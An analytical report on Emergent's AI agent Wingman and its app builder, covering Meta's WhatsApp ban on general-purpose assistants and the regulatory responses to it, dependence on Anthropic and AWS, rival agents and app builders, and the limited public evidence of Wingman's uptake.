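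Replies within the 24 hours were free for ordinary businesses until 1 October 2026, when Meta started charging for them too. In an example for Brazil, Meta (2026) uses a rate of 0.68 US cents a message. At that rate, ten replies a day would cost Emergent about $2 a month for each user. Gupshup (2026), which connects businesses to WhatsApp, reports that each business number gets 1,000 free replies a month. That would cover ten replies a day if each Wingman user had a separate number, but would make almost no difference if all users shared one.

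Emergent's exposure to Apple is less clear, because its launch post does not explain how Wingman connects to iMessage. Apple has long offered companies a customer-service channel called Messages for Business, but no open equivalent of Telegram's bots. Agent makers have often used Macs signed in to ordinary Apple accounts instead.

### Meta's ban on general-purpose assistants

Meta introduced the ban in October 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026. The terms, as quoted by the technology site 9to5Mac, forbid AI companies to use the business platform to offer AI as the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". Meta decides what counts as primary "in its sole discretion". A hotel can still use an AI model to answer its guests, but OpenAI can't offer ChatGPT through a WhatsApp number. The ban doesn't affect Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, because it is built into WhatsApp.

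Competition regulators objected to that advantage. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and in March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back into WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026* (Sarram, 2025) puts the fee at roughly 6 to 15 US cents a message. Ten replies a day would have cost $18 to $45 a month per user, which could exceed the $20 that Wingman users probably pay. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

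Meta stopped charging in the EU on 13 May. On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the free WhatsApp access that AI companies had before the ban and to maintain it during the investigation (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The order can last until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal.

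Meta also complained that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. That objection was weak in June, when ordinary businesses didn't pay for replies either, but it is stronger now because a busy hotel in Spain has to pay for replies that an AI company can send for free.

Türkiye's competition authority imposed its own temporary measures in June, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta* reported, and Brazil's regulator had acted in January. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, sets out the result:

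| User's phone number | General-purpose assistants | Charge to the AI company for replies |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway | Allowed | None since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Allowed | Yes |
| Türkiye | Allowed since 15 October 2026 | None |
| Everywhere else, including India and the US | Banned | |

### Whether the ban covers Wingman

Meta doesn't appear to have ruled publicly on Wingman, but the wording of the ban probably covers it. People message Wingman to use an AI agent, so the AI is the product and not a side feature of a business such as a hotel or shop. Sarram, whose company sells customer-service agents for WhatsApp, thinks a "personal AI assistant" sold through the app is likely to break the rules.

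Emergent could argue that Wingman is a business tool for a limited set of office chores, as it has marketed the agent since at least May. But Wingman also researches and writes on request, much like a general assistant. Meta makes the final decision, and its *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (2026) allows it to limit or remove a company's access for breaking its terms.

Emergent's timing was surprising. Sarram reports that Meta gave AI companies 90 days from 15 January to stop replying to users on WhatsApp. That period would have ended on 15 April, the day Emergent launched Wingman and advertised WhatsApp as the first of its three apps. Meta doesn't seem to have cut Wingman off since. It may have approved the agent, treated it as an ordinary business service, or not enforced the ban.

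The exceptions depend on the user's phone number, not where the AI company is based. For now, they cover a florist in Munich but not the designer in Bengaluru. Brazil is the only non-European country on Meta's list from the regions Emergent highlighted in its launch post.

If Meta blocked Wingman, users could move to Telegram or iMessage, but Emergent's argument that people can keep using the app they already have would be much weaker. The effect on current revenue would probably be small, because customers don't need WhatsApp to use the app builder. The ban also shouldn't affect a clinic that builds an agent to answer its own patients.

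Meta does compete for that kind of work, though. Its Business Agent answers customers' questions on WhatsApp for about 4 to 5 cents a message, including delivery. Meta estimates that a business in Brazil would pay 2 to 3 cents a message for an outside agent with a simpler model, or 9 to 10 cents with a more complex one. Meta benefits from making its own product look cheap, but even by its figures, a clinic could save money by using a simpler outside agent for questions about opening hours.

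### Reliance on Anthropic and Amazon

AWS says Emergent was the first company to run its entire production workload (the work it does for real customers) on Claude Platform on AWS. This Anthropic service runs on Amazon's infrastructure. If "entire" is accurate, Wingman also uses Claude. But Emergent's app builder lets users choose models from other companies, so AWS may be describing only the work that Emergent gives to Claude.

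A model supplier limits how much work each customer can send in a given time. An app builder whose advertising succeeds can hit that limit just as thousands of new users arrive, and their agents will stall. Madhav Jha told AWS that Amazon's help in securing enough capacity was "extremely pivotal for our growth", because Emergent could then market itself aggressively without worrying about downtime. His account, which AWS published as customer praise, also implies that a less generous supplier could have slowed Emergent down.

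Model prices affect the cost of every job Emergent's agents do. In the earlier hypothetical example, running the agents costs $12 of a customer's $20 subscription, which leaves a gross margin of 40%. If the supplier raised its prices by a quarter, the cost would rise to $15 and the margin would drop to 25%. If it halved them, the cost would fall to $6 and the margin would rise to 70%.

The price of a given level of model ability has fallen quickly, which helps Emergent. Emergent charges in credits, so it can switch to a cheaper model for the same job and keep the saving. It can also use cheap models for easy steps and expensive ones for hard steps. But other app builders benefit from the same price cuts, and if one lowers its own prices, Emergent will be under pressure to do the same. Customers also attempt harder projects as models improve, and those need more work from the agents.

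Anthropic is a competitor as well as a supplier. Emergent's launch post named it as one of Wingman's rivals, along with Microsoft and OpenClaw, but argued that these rivals mostly served developers and large companies. That distinction is weak, because anyone can use the Claude chatbot to draft an email. Anthropic can also offer an agent without paying another company for the model, and can design it around a new model before outside customers have access.

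For now, Anthropic has good reasons to help Emergent. It earns money whenever Emergent's agents use Claude, and it has promoted the company in a customer story. An Anthropic engineer also judged VibeCon, the building contest Emergent held in San Francisco in October.

Emergent could change suppliers. It once restructured its agent system around Claude in two weeks, so a move to another company's models might take weeks or months, including retesting everything. Google, which invested in Emergent through its AI Futures Fund, would be one alternative. Amazon would probably be easier to replace than Anthropic, because Anthropic also sells Claude directly and through other cloud companies.

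### Wingman's competitors

In May, LAFFAZ asked Mukund Jha how Wingman would win if people stuck with free agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. He repeated the argument made at Wingman's launch, that it needs no new app or technical set-up.

That is a good argument against OpenClaw. Harvard's D3 research institute explains that OpenClaw runs from the command line and assumes its users know Python and Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Few florists have those skills, but other companies saw the same opportunity. When Wingman launched, SiliconANGLE listed Genspark Claw, Nvidia's NemoClaw and Zencoder's Zenflow Work as similar responses to OpenClaw. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that Hermes, another open-source agent, became easier to use in late April and May, and that OpenClaw's inventor had joined OpenAI.

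The argument is much weaker against two later agents from far larger companies. OpenAI launched Dots in September for its more expensive plans and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. CNA reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, by 21 October, about a month and a half after sign-ups opened there.

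| | Set-up | Price | Known reach | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman | Open a chat and sign in to other services | $1 for the first month, then probably $20 a month | No published user count | Emergent and its suppliers |
| OpenClaw | Install and maintain it, with some technical skill | Free, but the user usually pays for a model | 302,000 stars on GitHub by early April | The user, though an outside model usually processes the text |
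| Dots | Connect accounts | Included in a $20-a-month OpenAI subscription | No user count found | OpenAI |
| Muse | Create an account and connect services | Unclear | Over 10 million accounts in the US and Canada | Meta |

These reach figures measure different things. A GitHub star is a bookmark, so some of the 302,000 people who starred OpenClaw may never have installed it. Muse's total counts accounts, including any that people have abandoned. Even so, Muse clearly reached a mass audience quickly, since it would have a million users if only one account in ten were still active.

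Price is now a problem for Wingman. It likely costs $20 a month, the same as an OpenAI subscription that includes Dots and OpenAI's other products. People who already have that subscription would have to pay for a second one to use Wingman. Emergent could cut its price, but OpenAI could probably afford to go lower because it doesn't have to buy its models from another company.

OpenAI and Meta can also run their agents on their own models, while Emergent has to send users' email to an outside supplier. A user worried about confidentiality may prefer to trust one company instead of two or three. Others may trust a small company that earns its money from subscriptions more than they trust Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising.

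Wingman may have an advantage in how much control it gives users. Jha told LAFFAZ that users can set their own trust boundaries when they sign up, and that Wingman needs human input for any outbound action, including a single email or meeting invitation. That is stricter than the rule in the launch post. But rivals can copy these controls quickly, and the Claude chatbot already has similar settings.

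Wingman's best opportunity may be in countries such as India, where small businesses rely on WhatsApp. Zuckerberg's account total for Muse covered only the US and Canada, so Wingman may have faced less competition from Muse elsewhere. But Meta's ban on general-purpose assistants still applies in India, so Emergent's most powerful competitor could shut it out of that market.

### Lovable and Replit

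Emergent's app builder competes most directly with Lovable, a Swedish company that also lets people build software by describing it. Lovable had $200 million in annual recurring revenue in November 2025 and $400 million in March 2026, according to *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika* (Constantin, 2026). In September, an interviewer at a Salesforce conference said the $200 million had tripled in nine months, which would make it about $600 million. *You (Still) Can’t Vibe-Code a Product* (Brodzinski, 2026) puts the figure at over $500 million.

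Emergent's latest run-rate figure is $120 million, for July, so Lovable is four to five times its size. In March, Lovable's revenue was about four times Emergent's. Tripling in nine months requires growth of about 13% a month, while Emergent averaged 3.7% a month between February and July.

The two companies label their figures differently but may calculate them in much the same way. Brodzinski, who distrusts both, calls annual recurring revenue a "vanity metric". If Lovable's figure covers only subscriptions and contracts, its lead is larger than the reported figures show, because Emergent's run rate also includes one-off purchases of credits.

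Investors seem to have noticed that Emergent was growing much more slowly than Lovable. Lovable raised $400 million in August at a valuation of $13.3 billion, or 22 to 27 times its reported revenue. A month earlier, Emergent's investors had valued it at 12.5 times its run rate.

Lovable has more large customers. Employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 build with it, while Emergent gets most of its revenue from small and medium businesses. But their sales pitches are almost the same. Anton Osika, Lovable's chief executive, argues that people "close to the problem" should build the software, and Jha used nearly the same words in Emergent's July funding announcement. A small business choosing between them will probably care more about price and results than about which company had smaller firms in mind.

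Replit is harder to compare because its latest revenue is unclear. Replit was much faster than Emergent in TechRadar's test, and speed matters to beginners because they often need several attempts to explain what they want.

### One service to build and run a business

Emergent plans to answer these competitors with an "operating system" for businesses. According to AWS, owners would build their software there and then use specialised agents as AI employees. Emergent is already moving into customer support, lead generation and everyday business processes.

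The clinic owner has good reasons to get both the booking system and the agent from Emergent. Emergent's agents designed the system, so they could have the details of where it stores appointments and what the receptionist may change. An agent could remind patients about appointments, offer cancelled slots to others and report a fault to the builder when bookings fail. The owner would also have a single company to pay and to call when something went wrong.

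The plan would help Emergent even more, because an agent that answers email every day would give customers a reason to keep buying credits after they finish an app. That could make Emergent's revenue steadier.

A service that combines Wingman with Emergent's app builder is worth paying for only if the two work better together than separate products would. Emergent hasn't shown that yet. The connectors it highlighted at launch are for other companies' services, such as Gmail and Slack, which rival agents can also use. In the launch post, Emergent presents the builder as a separate next step for Wingman users who want to create their own product, and does not describe Wingman managing an app the user has built. On Wingman's product page, Emergent offers to "run your entire business with one Standard Plan", but it is unclear whether that plan includes the app builder.

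The VibeCon winners offer modest support for combining software and agents. Aryan Daga and Yeabsira Teshome won with Manceps, a system for small trucking companies. Its agents track available trucks, match them with loads and coordinate with brokers and drivers. Daga drew on his family's logistics business in India. But the 175 contestants were chosen from about 2,000 applicants and built their projects in a weekend, so the contest shows little about what ordinary small businesses will pay for. And because Manceps has its own agents, a trucking company that used it might not need Wingman.

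### Whether businesses will still need the apps

Jha's case for Wingman may weaken the case for Emergent's app builder. He argued in his Fortune column that most people need an agent inside the tools they already use. If so, they may have less reason to build new ones. For example, business owners who would rather send a message than open a dashboard may need fewer dashboards.

Others in the industry expect something similar. A former principal engineer for Google's Docs suite who helped build Sheets wrote in Fortune (2026) that a small team had made a working copy of Sheets in a few days. The copy was worse than the original, but the engineer argued that apps lose value when they take days to build instead of years. Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, interviewed Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and got the impression that companies selling software-making tools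 are planning for a world where software starts to disappear.

Agents can replace some apps much more easily than others. Someone who wants to convert a budget into Bitcoin can ask an agent instead of using a calculator app. An agent could also take the clinic's bookings by chat, but the clinic would still need its database, logins and protection against double bookings. Agents may replace the booking page before they replace the system behind it. Both Emergent and its competitors can build that system.

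Critics also doubt that AI-built products last. Brodzinski followed up three startups built with Lovable that had reported impressive early revenue:

- **Quicktables** reported €90,000 in annual recurring revenue after two months. Its owners later sold it with little publicity.
- **Lumoo** reported €700,000 after nine months and aimed for €1 million by the end of 2025. Brodzinski found no announcement that it had got there.
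- **Plinq** reported $450,000 after three months. A later report put its actual revenue at about $100,000 over six months, or $200,000 a year.

Plinq is the strongest of these examples, because its later revenue was less than half the advertised rate. The other two are weaker evidence, because a quiet sale isn't necessarily a failure and a company can miss a public target and still do well. Three startups are a tiny sample, although Brodzinski chose companies promoted as success stories, which should have been among the best cases. Lumoo and Plinq both raised money afterwards, but Osika was a prominent investor in each, so the funding is weak evidence that independent investors had confidence in them.

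These startups were trying to sell software to the public, which is harder than making a tool for one's own business. A roofer's job tracker has to keep working, but it doesn't have to attract customers. Osika's best example is also an internal tool, used by 300 McDonald's restaurants in the Nordic countries. This favours Emergent's focus on small businesses. However, someone still has to fix the roofer's tracker when it breaks, and Emergent has not published how many of its apps remain in use after a year.

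### Evidence of Wingman's uptake

Emergent regularly announces its total users and apps, but it doesn't appear to have published how many people use Wingman, how many pay for it or how many tasks it completes. Customer comments on the product page show only that it has some users. Emergent did not mention Wingman in its July funding release, when the agent had been available for three months, and left it out again in November.

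The most likely explanation is that few people use Wingman compared with the app builder. Emergent may also have wanted to keep both announcements simple, or it may be making Wingman part of a wider set of business agents. The AWS profile supports the last possibility because it describes agents in the same three messaging apps without naming Wingman.

In April Emergent promised to help customers "run" their businesses. In July Jha spoke more narrowly of people who could "build and run the software their business needs", and Emergent used similar wording in November. Emergent could keep that narrower promise with good hosting and maintenance, even if nobody used Wingman.
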